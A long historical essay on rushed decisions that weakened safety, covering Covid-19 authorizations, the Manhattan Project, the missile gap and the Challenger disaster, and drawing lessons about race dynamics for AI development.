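Critics' best evidence against the FDA comes from the first weeks of the pandemic. FDA's *Emergency Use Authorization* lists a declaration for Covid-19 tests that took effect on 4 February 2020. Hospital laboratories often develop their own tests without asking the FDA, but its emergency policy required them to get an EUA. The federal government's test kits were faulty, so most laboratories had no usable test until 29 February, when the FDA let them begin testing while they applied. In March the FDA was too lenient and let companies sell antibody tests without review.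 Many were inaccurate, and the agency tightened the rules in May.

The FDA also kept AstraZeneca's American trial on hold for more than six weeks after a volunteer in Britain developed a neurological illness. Regulators in Britain let the trial there resume within a week. They also authorized Pfizer's vaccine nine days before the FDA did.

Some researchers proposed testing the vaccines much faster through human challenge trials, in which researchers vaccinate some of the volunteers and then deliberately expose all of them to the virus. Pfizer's trial needed so many people because fewer than 1 in 200 participants caught Covid-19 during the period that counted toward the result. A challenge trial might need only 100. If a healthy person in their twenties had around a 1 in 10,000 risk of dying once infected, the chance of any death among 100 such volunteers would be at most about 1%. Tens of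 thousands of people offered to take part.

Opponents of challenge trials pointed out that doctors had no reliable treatment and did not know the virus's long-term effects. Tests on young volunteers also could not show whether a vaccine protected the elderly, and 100 people are too few to reveal uncommon side effects. Supporters could reply that the large trials were already collecting safety data, so a challenge trial only had to show sooner whether a vaccine worked.

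Preparation was a bigger obstacle. Researchers had to manufacture the virus to medical standards and find a dose that would infect people without making them seriously ill. Britain's first Covid-19 challenge study did not begin until March 2021. It infected 18 of its volunteers, and none became seriously ill. With an earlier start and more money, researchers might have had results on a vaccine by autumn 2020, but few doses would have been available even then. Pfizer had to halve its 2020 production target to 50 million doses.

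The possible gain was still large. Researchers at Imperial College London estimated that vaccines prevented 14.4 million deaths worldwide in their first year of use, or 19.8 million counting Covid-19 deaths missing from official records. A 2025 study led by John Ioannidis of Stanford estimated about 2.5 million through 2024, mainly because it assumed that Covid-19 was less deadly and the vaccines less protective. All three estimates are far larger than the known number of deaths from side effects.

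### The end of the Covid-19 authorizations

The law sets no deadline for ending an emergency declaration. The World Health Organization ended its Covid-19 emergency in May 2023, but the FDA did not revoke the EUAs for the Pfizer, Moderna and Novavax vaccines until 27 August 2025. *Revocation of Emergency Use of Three Biological Products; Availability* (FDA, 2025) cites approved vaccines and widespread immunity, and states that safety concerns were not the basis for the decision. The remaining approvals covered people aged 65 and over, and younger people with a condition that put them at high risk. RAPS (2025) gives minimum ages of six months for Moderna's vaccine, five years for Pfizer's and 12 for Novavax's.

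In June 2026 the health secretary determined that the remaining declarations were no longer justified. EUAs for tests and other devices will end on 26 December 2026, and those for drugs on 29 June 2027. The government's reason was that approved treatments are now widely available, according to Big Molecule Watch's *HHS Sets Timeline to End COVID-19 Emergency Use Authorizations* (2026). Manufacturers will have to seek ordinary approval to keep selling their products.

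Six Covid-19 drugs still appear in the FDA's *Emergency Use Authorizations for Drugs and Non-Vaccine Biological Products*. One is the antiviral Lagevrio, which the FDA authorized in December 2021 for some high-risk patients who can't use other treatments. A year later, a British trial of more than 25,000 mostly vaccinated people found that about 1% went to hospital or died whether or not they took it, although it seemed to speed recovery. Another is Pemgarda, an antibody for people whose immune systems respond poorly to vaccines. These patients could lose access to it if the FDA doesn't approve it in time.

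HHS's *12th Amendment to Declaration Under the Public Readiness and Emergency Preparedness Act* (2024) extended manufacturers' legal protection for Covid-19 products to the end of 2029. In 1976 drug companies had refused to bottle the swine flu vaccine without such protection, and Congress later gave health secretaries the power to grant it in an emergency. Injured people generally cannot sue unless there was wilful misconduct, and must apply to a federal compensation programme instead. By mid-2025 that programme had received more than 13,000 Covid-19 claims and paid a few dozen.

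## Was the urgency justified by the facts?

Officials who took safety shortcuts usually said a danger left them no time to wait. That claim fails if the danger doesn't exist, if the rival is much further behind than people fear, or if the deadline has nothing to do with either. American fears of a German atomic bomb were reasonable in 1942. By the end of 1944 there was strong evidence that Germany was far from building one, but the Manhattan Project did not slow down.

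In a race, the cost of delay depends on how likely it is that the rival is really racing (*q*), how much a month's delay adds to the chance that a racing rival wins (*d*), and how many lives its victory would cost (*L*):

cost of a month's delay = *q* × *d* × *L*

If *L* is five million, *q* is 50% and *d* is 2%, a month's delay causes 50,000 deaths on average. If new intelligence cuts *q* to 1% and *d* to 0.1%, the average falls to 50. A precaution that takes only minutes, like using the spacers Louis Slotin left out of his plutonium experiment, adds almost no expected deaths in any race.

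### How close was Germany to a bomb?

Chemists in Berlin had discovered fission in late 1938, and according to the Nuclear Museum many people believed that Germany might be as much as two years ahead. The German army took over the research in September 1939, but *Piles of piles* (Reed, 2020) describes how it lost interest. In December 1941, with the invasion of the Soviet Union stalling, an army official told the research institutes that their work was justified only if they were certain it would be useful in the foreseeable future. The army then cut its funding and handed control to a civilian research council. In early June 1942 the physicist Werner Heisenberg told Albert Speer, the armaments minister, that Germany could not build a bomb because it had no way of enriching uranium on a large scale. Speer approved only modest work.

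The United States made the opposite decision in the same months. In March 1942 President Roosevelt wrote that time was "very much of the essence." On 22 June, Arthur Compton warned that Germany might drop atomic bombs in 1943, a year before the American ones were due. He had no intelligence from Germany and assumed that German physicists knew what he knew. That was a sensible assumption, since the historian Mark Walker judges that the two projects had achieved similar results until that summer.

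After that, the German and American programmes were not comparable. *How Realistic Was the Threat of "Hitler's Atomic Bomb"?* (Popp, de Klerk and Reed, 2026) cites an estimate of 10 million marks for the entire German programme, against $2 billion for the American one. Germany produced about 14 tonnes of uranium metal during the war, while the X-10 pilot reactor at Oak Ridge alone held 100 tonnes.

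Popp and colleagues conclude that a German uranium bomb was out of reach, but that a few plutonium bombs might just have been possible if Germany had started a large project by mid-1940. A reactor makes about 0.75 grams of plutonium a day for each megawatt of power. A 100-megawatt German reactor would therefore have needed

6,000 g ÷ (0.75 × 100 g a day) = 80 days

to make enough for one bomb, compared with about 11 days for Hanford's three reactors. Germany never got a reactor to sustain a chain reaction, and its physicists never worked out properly how a bomb would function. Walker thinks they did what they could with what they had, and Popp and colleagues sharply disagree, but neither thinks that a bomb was near.

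It was still reasonable to fear that Hitler would pay for an atomic bomb. Germany spent 2 billion marks on the V-2 rocket, and Popp and colleagues think this was about as heavy a burden on its economy as the Manhattan Project was on America's. General Groves also worried that the Germans would use forced labour and ignore safety precautions to go faster.

### What did the Allies know?

Paul Rosbaud, an Austrian scientist, spied for the British in Berlin. Military History Now's *The Bomb That Wasn't Needed* (2018) reports that he learned of the German decision within days, at a gathering of physicists in a restaurant, and blames Allied intelligence agencies for not sharing the news.

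German scientific journals also contained clues about the state of Germany's bomb work. Popp and colleagues count some 500 papers on nuclear physics and cosmic rays in these journals during the war, many by physicists a bomb project would have needed. Rudolf Peierls, who had helped to start the British bomb project, studied the early papers and found no sign of a crash programme. In March 1944 Oppenheimer noticed a paper suggesting that the Germans were far behind, though he warned it could be a trick. The Americans probably never studied the journals systematically.

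Other evidence was worrying. The New York Review of Books mentions that Germany was accumulating heavy water, and that the only use anyone could think of for it was producing a chain reaction in uranium.

| Date | Evidence about Germany | American response |
|---|---|---|
| End of 1943 | British intelligence concluded that Germany had no serious bomb project | In January 1944 Groves agreed that a German bomb was unlikely but refused to rely on this |
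| First half of 1944 | More reports pointed the same way, and bombing was damaging German industry | By June Henry Stimson, the Secretary of War, was describing the race to members of Congress in the past tense |
| November 1944 | Papers captured in Strasbourg showed only small-scale research | Samuel Goudsmit, the chief scientist of the mission that found them, concluded that Germany had no bomb and would not have one soon |
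| April 1945 | Troops captured the last German experimental reactor, in a cave at Haigerloch | Groves was finally convinced, and work continued for use against Japan |

Groves had a point in early 1944, because failing to find a secret project does not prove there isn't one. But the Manhattan Project employed about 125,000 people at its peak that year. The more Groves learned about the effort a bomb required, the harder it should have been for him to believe that Germany was hiding a project of similar size while the Allies were bombing it.

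### Why Rotblat left and others stayed

Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist, had come to Los Alamos with the British team because he wanted to deter Hitler from using a bomb. Four decades later, in *Rotblat Account*, he recalled hearing Groves say over dinner in March 1944 that the bomb's real purpose was to subdue the Soviets. He was shocked but kept working because, as he explained in an interview quoted in *Joseph Rotblat*, he could not rule out that the Germans would find a shortcut. When he learned in late 1944 that they had given up on building a bomb long before, he asked to leave, and he sailed for Britain on Christmas Eve.

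Rotblat seems to have been the only scientist who left Los Alamos for this reason. The security chief made him promise not to tell anyone why, and they agreed on a cover story about his wife, whom he had left behind in Poland. Daniel Ellsberg, a former nuclear planner, wrote that officials threatened to deport Rotblat. Rotblat described a security file that falsely accused him of spying for the Soviets.

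Rotblat thought most of his colleagues were content to let others decide how their work would be used. Of those who worried about it, many wanted to see whether the bomb would work, some thought it would save American lives in the war with Japan, and some feared for their careers.

The war with Japan was still a serious argument for urgency after Germany surrendered in May 1945. People were dying every day in Asia, so ending the war sooner might have justified some haste. But Japan was not close to building a bomb, so this argument had nothing to do with a race, and the risks and benefits of haste had to be weighed separately. The argument no longer applied by the time of Harry Daghlian's fatal experiment that August.

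### Belfield's argument

Belfield (2022), in *Are you really in a race?*, argues that brilliant and well-meaning people have twice joined a race that the other side was not running, and he warns AI researchers against making the same mistake. His first case is the German atomic bomb. He writes that Hitler decided against it in 1942, but Reed and Walker attribute the decision to the army and say that Speer later did not reverse it.

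His second case is the "missile gap." In October 1957 the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first satellite. A month later a report warned President Eisenhower that the Soviets were ahead in intercontinental missiles, which could destroy American bombers on the ground. The Air Force and the CIA expected the Soviets to have several hundred missiles by 1960 or 1961. Ellsberg was then an analyst at RAND, a research institute that advised the Air Force. He worked 70-hour weeks and didn't join the pension scheme because he doubted he would live to collect it.

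By his account, a 1961 intelligence estimate found four Soviet missiles, against about 40 American ones. The declassified estimate of September 1961 gives a range of 10 to 25 Soviet launchers, so four is probably the number analysts had positively identified. Either figure is far below several hundred. Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev had been bluffing when he boasted of turning out missiles "like sausages."

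The danger was real in that the Soviet Union had tested an intercontinental missile and could have built many more. But the Soviet Union was not close to having a force that could disarm the United States. Fear of a surprise attack also led the Air Force to keep some bombers in the air with hydrogen bombs on board. In January 1961, one of these bombers broke up over North Carolina and dropped two bombs, one of which went through most of the steps needed to explode.

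The Soviets had better grounds for hurrying because they were behind. But the anniversary deadline their commanders wanted to meet when the R-16 exploded in 1960 had nothing to do with how many missiles America had.

Belfield estimates that the American efforts brought nuclear weapons forward by perhaps a decade and intercontinental missiles by about five years, though both figures are guesses. The United States kept building missiles after the missile gap turned out to be imaginary, which suggests that fear of the gap was not its only reason for building them.

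### Was it wrong to race?

One reader replied that Belfield's essay suffered from hindsight bias, arguing that a Nazi monopoly on the bomb would have been so terrible that the scientists were right to race under uncertainty. Belfield largely agreed, and had already written that they were "arguably right" given what they knew. *Why policy makers should beware claims of new 'arms races'*, published later in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2022), goes further and calls them "surely right" in 1942.

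The Allies seem to have been right to race for the bomb. If Germany wasn't building one, they would waste money and bring a terrible weapon into the world sooner, but if they held back and Hitler got a bomb, they might lose London or the war. Even a modest chance of that was worth a large effort in 1942. The Allies also had other ways to reduce the danger, and in 1943 they attacked the Norwegian plant that supplied Germany's heavy water.

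Another reader objected that Belfield had picked two cases that suited him. He replied that he was telling a cautionary tale, not measuring how often people make this mistake. He also mentions other examples, such as the "bomber gap" of the mid-1950s, when American intelligence expected hundreds of Soviet long-range bombers but there were about 30. But American officials have also underestimated the Soviet Union. They expected it to take a decade to build an atomic bomb, and it tested one in August 1949, four years after Hiroshima.

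The Soviet bomb is the hardest case for Belfield, because the Soviet project was real. It started small during the war, after the physicist Georgy Flerov noticed that American journals had stopped publishing on fission and wrote to Stalin in April 1942. It became a crash programme after Hiroshima. If the United States had never built a bomb, it might eventually have faced a nuclear-armed Stalin.

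But the American project also sped up the Soviet one. Reed notes that the first Soviet reactor, completed by the end of 1946, followed a Hanford design that spies had stolen. And because the Soviet Union was four years behind, competition with it cannot justify shortcuts that saved days. The Army could have warned the ranchers near Trinity without giving the Soviet Union any advantage.

### The Moon and nerve gas

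The race to the Moon was real, but closer in some years than in others. The Soviet leadership did not approve a landing until August 1964, more than three years after Kennedy set his goal. Its Moon rocket, the N1, had 30 engines in its first stage. To save time and money, engineers never fired the complete stage on the ground before launch. All four launches failed between 1969 and 1972, and one destroyed its launch pad less than three weeks before Apollo 11 landed.

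The Soviets were much closer to flying cosmonauts around the Moon than to landing them on it. In September 1968 they sent tortoises around the Moon and got them back alive. NASA therefore had a real competitor when it sent Apollo 8 there that December. That is harder to say of the Apollo 1 test in January 1967, when the Soviets had not yet flown anyone in a Soyuz. Either way, the United States stood to lose prestige, and Kennedy had chosen the deadline himself.

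The danger from gas was greater than the Allies knew. Germany made about 12,000 tons of tabun, a nerve agent its chemists had discovered in 1936. The Allies understood what it was only in April 1945, after capturing shells filled with it. Germany never used it in battle. In May 1943 Hitler reportedly asked Otto Ambros, a chemist and industrialist, whether the Allies had nerve agents too. Ambros thought they probably did, partly because American journals had stopped mentioning related chemicals. He was wrong, but his mistake may have helped to deter Germany from using tabun.

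The prospect of a gas attack was a good reason for the US Navy to test its protective suits promptly. But the staff did not need to send a man with laryngitis back into the gas chamber, because resting him would hardly have delayed the results.

### Epidemics are easier to measure

Unlike a wartime enemy, a virus cannot deliberately mislead officials about the threat, so they can measure its spread by testing people and counting cases. The case for vaccinating everyone in the United States against swine flu in 1976 weakened with each month that the virus failed to spread. In 2020, the counts left no doubt that Covid-19 was spreading and killing people.

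COVID-19 was a real emergency, but it did not justify some hurried decisions, such as the authorization of hydroxychloroquine. Politics, rather than the virus, created the pressure to authorize a vaccine before the 2020 U.S. presidential election.

### Checking whether the reason for haste still holds

The people who set the pace needed better access to intelligence and someone independent to interpret it. Groves ran the bomb project and also controlled much of the American effort to investigate the German one, so he was judging evidence that could weaken the case for his own work. Most of his scientists saw none of that evidence. In 1961 the estimate that disproved the missile gap was so secret that few people arguing for more missiles could read it. Stimson could have asked a trusted official outside the Manhattan Project to assess the British findings of 1943 and advise him whether the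 haste was still necessary.

He could also have planned to ask that question again at set times, perhaps every six months and whenever an enemy surrendered. A review in December 1944 would probably not have stopped the bomb, but it could have considered each shortcut separately and restored the precautions that took little time. Officials can always reply that a threat remains possible, as President Ford's adviser did in July 1976, so they would also need to decide beforehand what evidence would change their minds.

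The Atomic Energy Commission's safety advisers did something like this review in 1947, and Hanford then became much cleaner while still producing plutonium. The Army could have done such a review in August 1945.

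## What do these decisions have in common?

No feature is common to all of these decisions, but several recur. The table compares nine cases. A stopping rule counts only if someone set it in advance.

| Case | Who set the deadline | What was known beforehand | Who bore the risk | Were they told? | Stopping rule | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trinity, 1945 | Groves, to suit the Potsdam conference | Two physicists had warned of dangerous fallout | People downwind | No | None after firing, only an evacuation threshold | Perhaps up to 1,000 cancers |
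| Navy gas chambers, 1943–45 | No fixed date; the Navy feared gas attacks | Mustard gas causes lasting lung and eye disease | Sailors | Only on arrival, and not fully | Intense reddening of the skin | Severe burns; lasting illness in an unknown number |
| B-29 bomber, 1944 | General Arnold | Engines overheated and caught fire | Aircrews | They knew flying was dangerous | None known | Five of 98 lost on the first mission, none to enemy fire |
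| Green Run, 1949 | The Air Force and Hanford, before the iodine decayed | Iodine contaminates pasture | About 100,000 neighbours | Not until 1986 | Weather conditions for starting, none known for stopping | Probably little harm and little use |
| Nevada tests, from 1951 | Atomic Energy Commission | Fallout would reach inhabited land | Families downwind | Mostly reassured; some late warnings | Weather rules | About 49,000 thyroid cancers (central estimate) |
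| Polio vaccine, 1955 | Federal officials, under political pressure | Trial batches had needed three sets of tests | Children and their contacts | They heard it was safe | None known | 164 severely paralysed, 10 dead (usual figures) |
| Soyuz 1, 1967 | Soviet leaders | All three test flights had failed | Vladimir Komarov | Probably, for the most part | None known | Komarov's death |
| Swine flu vaccine, 1976 | Health officials, because of egg supplies | Most advisers put the chance of a pandemic at 2–20% | Over 40 million people | Not about nerve disorders | None agreed | No pandemic; about 350 extra paralysis cases |
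| Covid-19 vaccines, 2020 | Developers and officials, because of the virus | Trials showed protection but could not reveal very rare side effects | Volunteers, then the public | Yes | Minimum follow-up before use; pauses for suspicious illnesses | Millions of lives saved; rare clots and heart inflammation |

### Six patterns and their exceptions

Many deadlines had little to do with the technology. Groves wanted the Trinity test done in time for Truman's meeting with Stalin, and Soviet leaders wanted a success in space around May Day. The swine flu programme is an exception, because manufacturers were about to lose the roosters they needed for fertile eggs. An outside deadline can be a good reason to hurry, as it was in 2020, but not when officials treat a date they could easily move as fixed.

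People who urged caution often had to prove that something would go wrong. Nikolai Kamanin saw no strong enough reason to object to Soyuz 1, though nobody had shown that it was safe. The physicists who asked whether an atomic bomb would ignite the atmosphere instead required themselves to show that it would not. The same laboratory was much less demanding about fallout. One obvious difference between the two risks is that igniting the atmosphere would have killed the physicists too.

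The people at risk often could not refuse. Families near Trinity and Hanford did not know they were at risk, and some of the men in the gas chambers said officers had threatened them with court martial. Komarov, by contrast, reportedly pressed for a crewed flight. Vaccines fall in between. Parents could refuse the polio vaccine in 1955, but their children could still catch polio from others who had received it.

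Secrecy often lasted long after it had any military purpose. In December 1946, according to the Advisory Committee on Human Radiation Experiments, a former Manhattan Project medical official recommended declassifying a report on the plutonium injections, but the new Atomic Energy Commission kept it secret. Deseret News' *Fear of suits bad publicity fueled secrecy* (1994) quotes a 1947 Commission memo barring the release of documents on human experiments that "might have adverse effect on public opinion or result in legal suits." Publicly, the Commission maintained that it kept secrets only for national security.

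That year the Commission's medical advisers also made informed consent a condition for declassifying an experiment. The Advisory Committee on Human Radiation Experiments found that the advisers did this in secret, and that officials evidently used the condition to keep some experiments hidden. Patients whose doctors had never asked for consent were therefore less likely to learn what had been done to them. As late as the early 1970s, officials reportedly cited bad publicity as a reason to withhold details of the injections. The polio vaccine does not fit this pattern of secrecy, because the government publicly withdrew Cutter's product within about two weeks.

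Fear of lawsuits encouraged both caution and secrecy at Trinity. Before the test, it helped persuade Groves to send out radiation monitors and prepare for an evacuation. Afterwards, it gave the Army a reason not to tell the Ratliff family why doctors kept visiting. In 1976 it delayed the swine flu vaccine, but officials did not use the delay to reconsider the programme. There is no sign that it affected Soyuz 1.

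Some shortcuts also continued after the emergency was over. Harry Daghlian's and Louis Slotin's fatal accidents happened after Japan had announced its surrender, as did most of the plutonium injections. The Green Run is a stranger case, because Hanford had already become much cleaner by then. The Advisory Committee on Human Radiation Experiments points out that Hanford's staff could judge the danger against existing guidelines for routine releases. But they deliberately relaxed some of the plant's safety procedures and released almost 28,000 curies of radioactive material, according to *Nuclear Health and Safety* (1993), a report by Congress's auditors, the GAO. The Army Air Forces, by contrast, lengthened pilot training in 1944, more than a year before the war ended.

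These patterns overlap, and secrecy probably mattered more than its single place on the list suggests. People who don't know about a danger can't refuse it, and they can't easily sue over it if the records stay secret.

### Normalization of deviance and the Challenger launch

The space shuttle *Challenger* broke apart 73 seconds after launch on 28 January 1986, killing all seven people on board. The sociologist Diane Vaughan used the accident to develop her theory of normalization of deviance in a 1996 book that popularized the term, according to Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study*.

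The shuttle's two booster rockets consisted of steel segments. At each joint a pair of rubber O-rings was supposed to keep hot gas from escaping, with the second ring as a backup. Neither NASA nor Thiokol, the company that made the boosters, expected the gas to touch the rings at all. The Rogers Commission's *Report of the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident* describes what happened when it did:

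| Date | What engineers found | What managers did |
|---|---|---|
| 1977 | The joint opened under pressure instead of closing | Kept the basic design |
| November 1981 | Gas had eaten 0.053 inches into an O-ring | Did not discuss it at the next flight's readiness review |
| 1982 | The backup ring might not seal | Reclassified the joint as having no backup, and kept flying |
| Early 1984 | More erosion | Accepted up to 0.090 inches, because a ring with 0.095 inches missing had sealed in a test |
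| April 1985 | Erosion of 0.171 inches in a nozzle joint | Imposed a launch constraint, then waived it six times in a row |

Vaughan argues in *System Effects* that each decision made sense to the people who made it. A flight with O-ring damage was often followed by one with less or none, so engineers thought their latest fix had worked. When something unusual happened, they thought it was unlikely to happen again. Eventually the damage became so common that it seemed a normal part of how the shuttle worked.

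Vaughan adds two other causes. The first is that NASA had to meet its schedule to keep its congressional funding. It still stopped flights for obvious dangers, such as a cracked fuel duct, but not for ambiguous ones that the shuttle seemed to tolerate. The second is that senior officials depended on the project's own engineers for information, a problem Vaughan calls structural secrecy. They could review the engineers' conclusions but had little means of testing them.

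The evening before the Challenger launch, forecasters expected about 26°F at lift-off. The coldest O-rings on any earlier flight had been at 53°F, and Thiokol's engineers recommended waiting for at least that temperature. A NASA official said he was "appalled" by the recommendation. During a break in the call, a Thiokol executive told Robert Lund, the head of engineering, to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat, and the company reversed its advice. Lund later told the Rogers Commission, "We had to prove to them that we weren't ready." He couldn't prove it because nobody had properly tested the joint in such cold.

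The managers did have some evidence about cold weather, but they looked at only part of it. They compared the temperatures of the flights that had O-ring damage, saw damage at both 53°F and 75°F, and concluded that temperature made little difference. The Rogers Commission added the undamaged flights. All four flights at 63°F or below had damage, compared with three of the 20 at 66°F or above. If temperature had no effect, the chance that all four cold flights would be among the seven damaged ones is

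(7/24) × (6/23) × (5/22) × (4/21) ≈ 0.3%

This somewhat overstates the evidence, because the Commission chose its dividing line after seeing the data. But the full record still gave a strong reason to wait for a warmer day.

Richard Feynman, a physicist on the Commission, compared the flights to Russian roulette. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003), on the loss of a second shuttle, rejects that comparison because NASA's managers believed they understood the problem, whereas someone playing Russian roulette knows the next shot may kill. Vaughan largely wrote the chapter that makes this argument, as *Critical Issues in the History of Spaceflight* (2006) notes, so the Board's agreement with her is not independent support.

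Vaughan writes that everyone at NASA knew about the O-ring problem, so hidden bad news cannot explain the accident. But the Commission found that the top launch managers did not know about the constraint or the six waivers. Some engineers had also never accepted the risk. In January 1979 a NASA branch chief signed a memo calling Thiokol's position on the joint "completely unacceptable." Gradual drift explains the years of flights with damaged rings better than it explains the night before the launch, when engineers stated the danger clearly and managers overruled them.

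### Which cases does the theory explain?

Drift requires repetition, so the theory best explains things people did many times. Before the Apollo 1 fire, years of flights with pure oxygen had made the gas look safe. Physicists at Los Alamos had assembled plutonium by hand many times before Slotin did it without spacers. The Windscale operators gradually left longer gaps between heat treatments of their reactor. In Nevada, the Army moved its soldiers much closer to the explosions within two years, but that was not pure drift, because the Army had pressed for the change despite a medical objection.

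Trinity does not fit, since no earlier atomic explosions had made anyone complacent. The Green Run was a single planned departure from normal practice. Soyuz 1 followed three failures and no successes, so its managers were gambling rather than becoming used to a risk. The gas tests also differ, because the researchers set out to find the point at which men got burned.

The polio vaccine partly fits this pattern. Officials took the trial's success as evidence that the vaccine would stay safe with fewer checks, but they made that mistake only once, on the day they licensed it.

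*The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* (Barkett, Graham and colleagues, 2026) applies the theory to AI companies and contrasts it with the "amoral calculator" model, in which managers weigh the risk and knowingly accept it. The distinction matters for prevention because a manager who has stopped noticing a danger may respond to a fresh review, whereas Groves had heard the warnings about fallout and preferred secrecy. Only someone with authority over him could have made him warn the ranchers.

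### What is missing from the comparison

The table has the same weakness as the managers' temperature comparison, because it mostly includes cases in which something went wrong. Suppose governments hurry 200 projects, 180 of them because of an outside deadline, and one in ten ends in disaster with or without such a deadline. Of the 20 disasters, 18 would have had an outside deadline. A historian who studied only the disasters would find that 90% had one, even though the deadlines did not make disaster more likely.

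The same problem affects the study by Barkett and colleagues, who chose three famous accidents because investigators had documented them thoroughly. They acknowledge that such cases show how drift works but not how often it leads to failure.

Haste that succeeds usually leaves much less evidence than haste that ends in disaster. No presidential commission investigated Apollo 8's safe return, or how Donald Blakeslee's pilots learned to fly the Mustang on the way to their targets. Hurried projects that saved a few months and harmed nobody may far outnumber the ones that appear in the histories.

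Eight of the nine cases in the table are wholly or largely American, but this is weak evidence that the United States took more shortcuts than other countries, because it has held many public inquiries and opened many of its files. Similarly, five of the seven known losses of one piece of foam from the shuttle's fuel tank happened on flights by *Columbia*. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board concluded that this was probably because cameras had filmed the area on 26 of *Columbia*'s 28 missions, compared with 14 of 30 for *Discovery*.

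Secrecy biases the record in the other direction by hiding failures. A historian writing in 1985 could not have included the Green Run. In late 1993 the public knew of 13 deliberate radioactive releases, and within two years the government had reported far more. The Los Angeles Times (1995) mentions 250 in New Mexico alone, whose full details came out only in 1994. Some harm will probably never be counted, because officials did not keep the records needed to trace it.

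The most useful comparisons are between similar projects that faced similar pressure. Hanford made plutonium with both short and long cooling times. The polio vaccine used in the trial went through more checks than the vaccine sold afterwards. Soyuz 1 and Apollo 8 each carried a crew after a flawed test flight. These pairs differ in other ways, so they cannot prove what caused the different outcomes, but they are better evidence than a list of disasters.

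### When did speed do the least harm?

Speed did less harm when people could undo a step or stop partway. Health officials could pause the Johnson & Johnson vaccine when blood clots appeared, whereas nobody could stop the radioactive cloud from spreading after the Trinity test. But the power to stop only helps if people use it. NASA had a formal launch constraint on the shuttle's O-rings, and the manager in charge of the boosters kept waiving it.

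Using informed volunteers made some hurried experiments much easier to defend. John Scott Haldane and his colleagues knew what chlorine could do when they breathed it to test masks, and the first people to receive Covid-19 vaccines knew that they were testing something new. But consent doesn't make a dangerous experiment safer, and it doesn't cover bystanders like the workers in the Seattle meat plant, who had not agreed to the risks of testing the B-29.

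Governments could also save time by risking money. The early orders for Covid-19 vaccines are the clearest example, and the Army took a similar risk when it ordered the B-29 before its first flight. The danger to crews grew when the Army sent the bombers overseas with faulty engines. Early production stays safe only if people are willing to store the product until it is ready, as Russell Alexander wanted to do with the swine flu vaccine.

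Independent monitoring helped when the monitors could gather their own evidence and reach someone with the power to act. At Bikini in 1946, Stafford Warren was an insider, but he had his own evidence and could take it straight to the admiral in charge. Before the *Challenger* accident, by contrast, NASA's safety staff depended on the organization they were checking for money and authority, and they could not run their own tests. The Rogers Commission recommended a separate safety office with direct authority over safety staff throughout the agency. NASA created the office but left each space centre's safety staff under the centre's director, and Vaughan writes that their funding still came from the activities they oversaw. This arrangement was still in place when *Columbia* was lost in 2003.

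## What does this history show about AI development?

The historical cases show that capable people in a hurry will skip precautions that would have taken almost no time, and AI developers are in a hurry too. The cases are much weaker evidence about how dangerous AI is. In 2026 the leading companies loosened some of their safety commitments but also stopped work after serious incidents.

### What researchers have taken from the atomic bomb

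*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that use nuclear history to draw lessons for AI policy. Hatz argues that the comparison can be useful, for example as a warning, although critics often object that the two technologies are too different to compare. In 1946 the United States proposed putting all dangerous atomic work under an international body. The Soviet Union rejected the plan because it looked like an attempt to lock in the American lead, and a similar proposal for AI could fail for the same reason.

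Ord treats the bomb's history as a source of hints, since events are unlikely to unfold the same way twice. One hint comes from a 1939 disagreement between the physicists Leo Szilard and Enrico Fermi over what it meant to be conservative. Szilard wanted to keep the idea of a nuclear chain reaction secret. Fermi thought it was conservative to play down the chance that the reaction would work, while Szilard thought it was conservative to assume it would and take precautions. Ord writes that AI researchers and safety experts have talked past each other in the same way, with the researchers cautiously assuming slow progress and the safety experts cautiously assuming fast progress.

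That March, Szilard, Fermi and Edward Teller discussed whether to publish papers on the chain reaction. Fermi wanted to publish, but he gave way because the other two were against it. When several groups can each act alone, the most optimistic one decides for everybody. Suppose five AI companies each have a 10% chance of wrongly judging a dangerous system to be safe. If their mistakes are independent, the chance that at least one of them releases it is

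1 − 0.9⁵ ≈ 41%

Ord also describes how ignorance about a rival can create new dangers. In late 1942 American scientists began to think about using radioactive material from reactors as a poison. They knew little about the German programme and feared that it had been running a reactor for years. By mid-1943 some of them had started theoretical work on such a weapon, and they stopped only after concluding that Germany was unlikely to use one. But better information may also speed up a race. Ord thinks that if Germany had known in 1942 how well the American project was going, it would very likely have expanded its own.

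### An experiment with a simulated AI race

In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) paired strangers online and had each play a company developing a technology. In every round, each player chose Safe or Unsafe development. Unsafe development moved a player forward one and a half steps instead of one and earned more points. The race lasted at least five rounds, and after that each round had a 20% chance of being the last. The player further ahead at the end won 100 points, worth £2, and players who tied shared the prize.

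Unsafe choices could cost the winner everything. The chance of losing all the points from the race was

maximum risk × share of rounds in which the player chose Unsafe

The maximum risk was 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group. Even at 90%, choosing Unsafe occasionally could raise a player's average score. If both players chose Safe for nine rounds, each would get 59 points. A player who chose Unsafe once, against a rival who never did, would win the race with 110.4 points but have a 10% chance of losing them, for an average of about 99.

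The researchers recruited 471 people and included 338 in their main analysis. Before collecting data, they predicted that players would choose Safe more often when the maximum risk was 90% than when it was 60%, and that a player's general willingness to gamble would affect their choices. The data supported neither prediction. Players in the 10% group, which the researchers added later, chose Unsafe somewhat more often than the others, so players did not ignore the risk altogether.

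The clearest other pattern was that players tended to copy their rivals. The odds that a player would choose Unsafe were a little more than twice as high if the rival had just done so. In another analysis, which allowed for differences between pairs, this effect was smaller and fell just short of statistical significance.

The evidence for the finding in the paper's title is weaker. Players who were behind took more risk after rounds in which both had chosen Safe, but this effect was statistically significant in only one of the two full models. After rounds in which only the player had chosen Unsafe, the estimated effect was in the opposite direction.

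The experiment also had no version without a race, so it cannot show that competition made people less careful. The players risked only their own small winnings, whereas an AI company can put other people at risk. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for slower AI development, paid for part of the research. The copying result still suggests a plausible way one company's shortcut could lead to another's, but a new experiment is needed to test this.

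### Haste and caution in 2026

Barkett and colleagues argue that AI companies have the same weaknesses that led to earlier disasters. One of their examples is the Boeing 737 MAX, an airliner model involved in two crashes, in 2018 and 2019. Boeing employees had done much of the safety work that the US aviation regulator was supposed to oversee. AI companies similarly write and enforce most of their own safety rules. Barkett and colleagues add that the companies treat each release that goes well as evidence that the next will be safe, and that warnings from safety staff may not reach the people who decide on releases.

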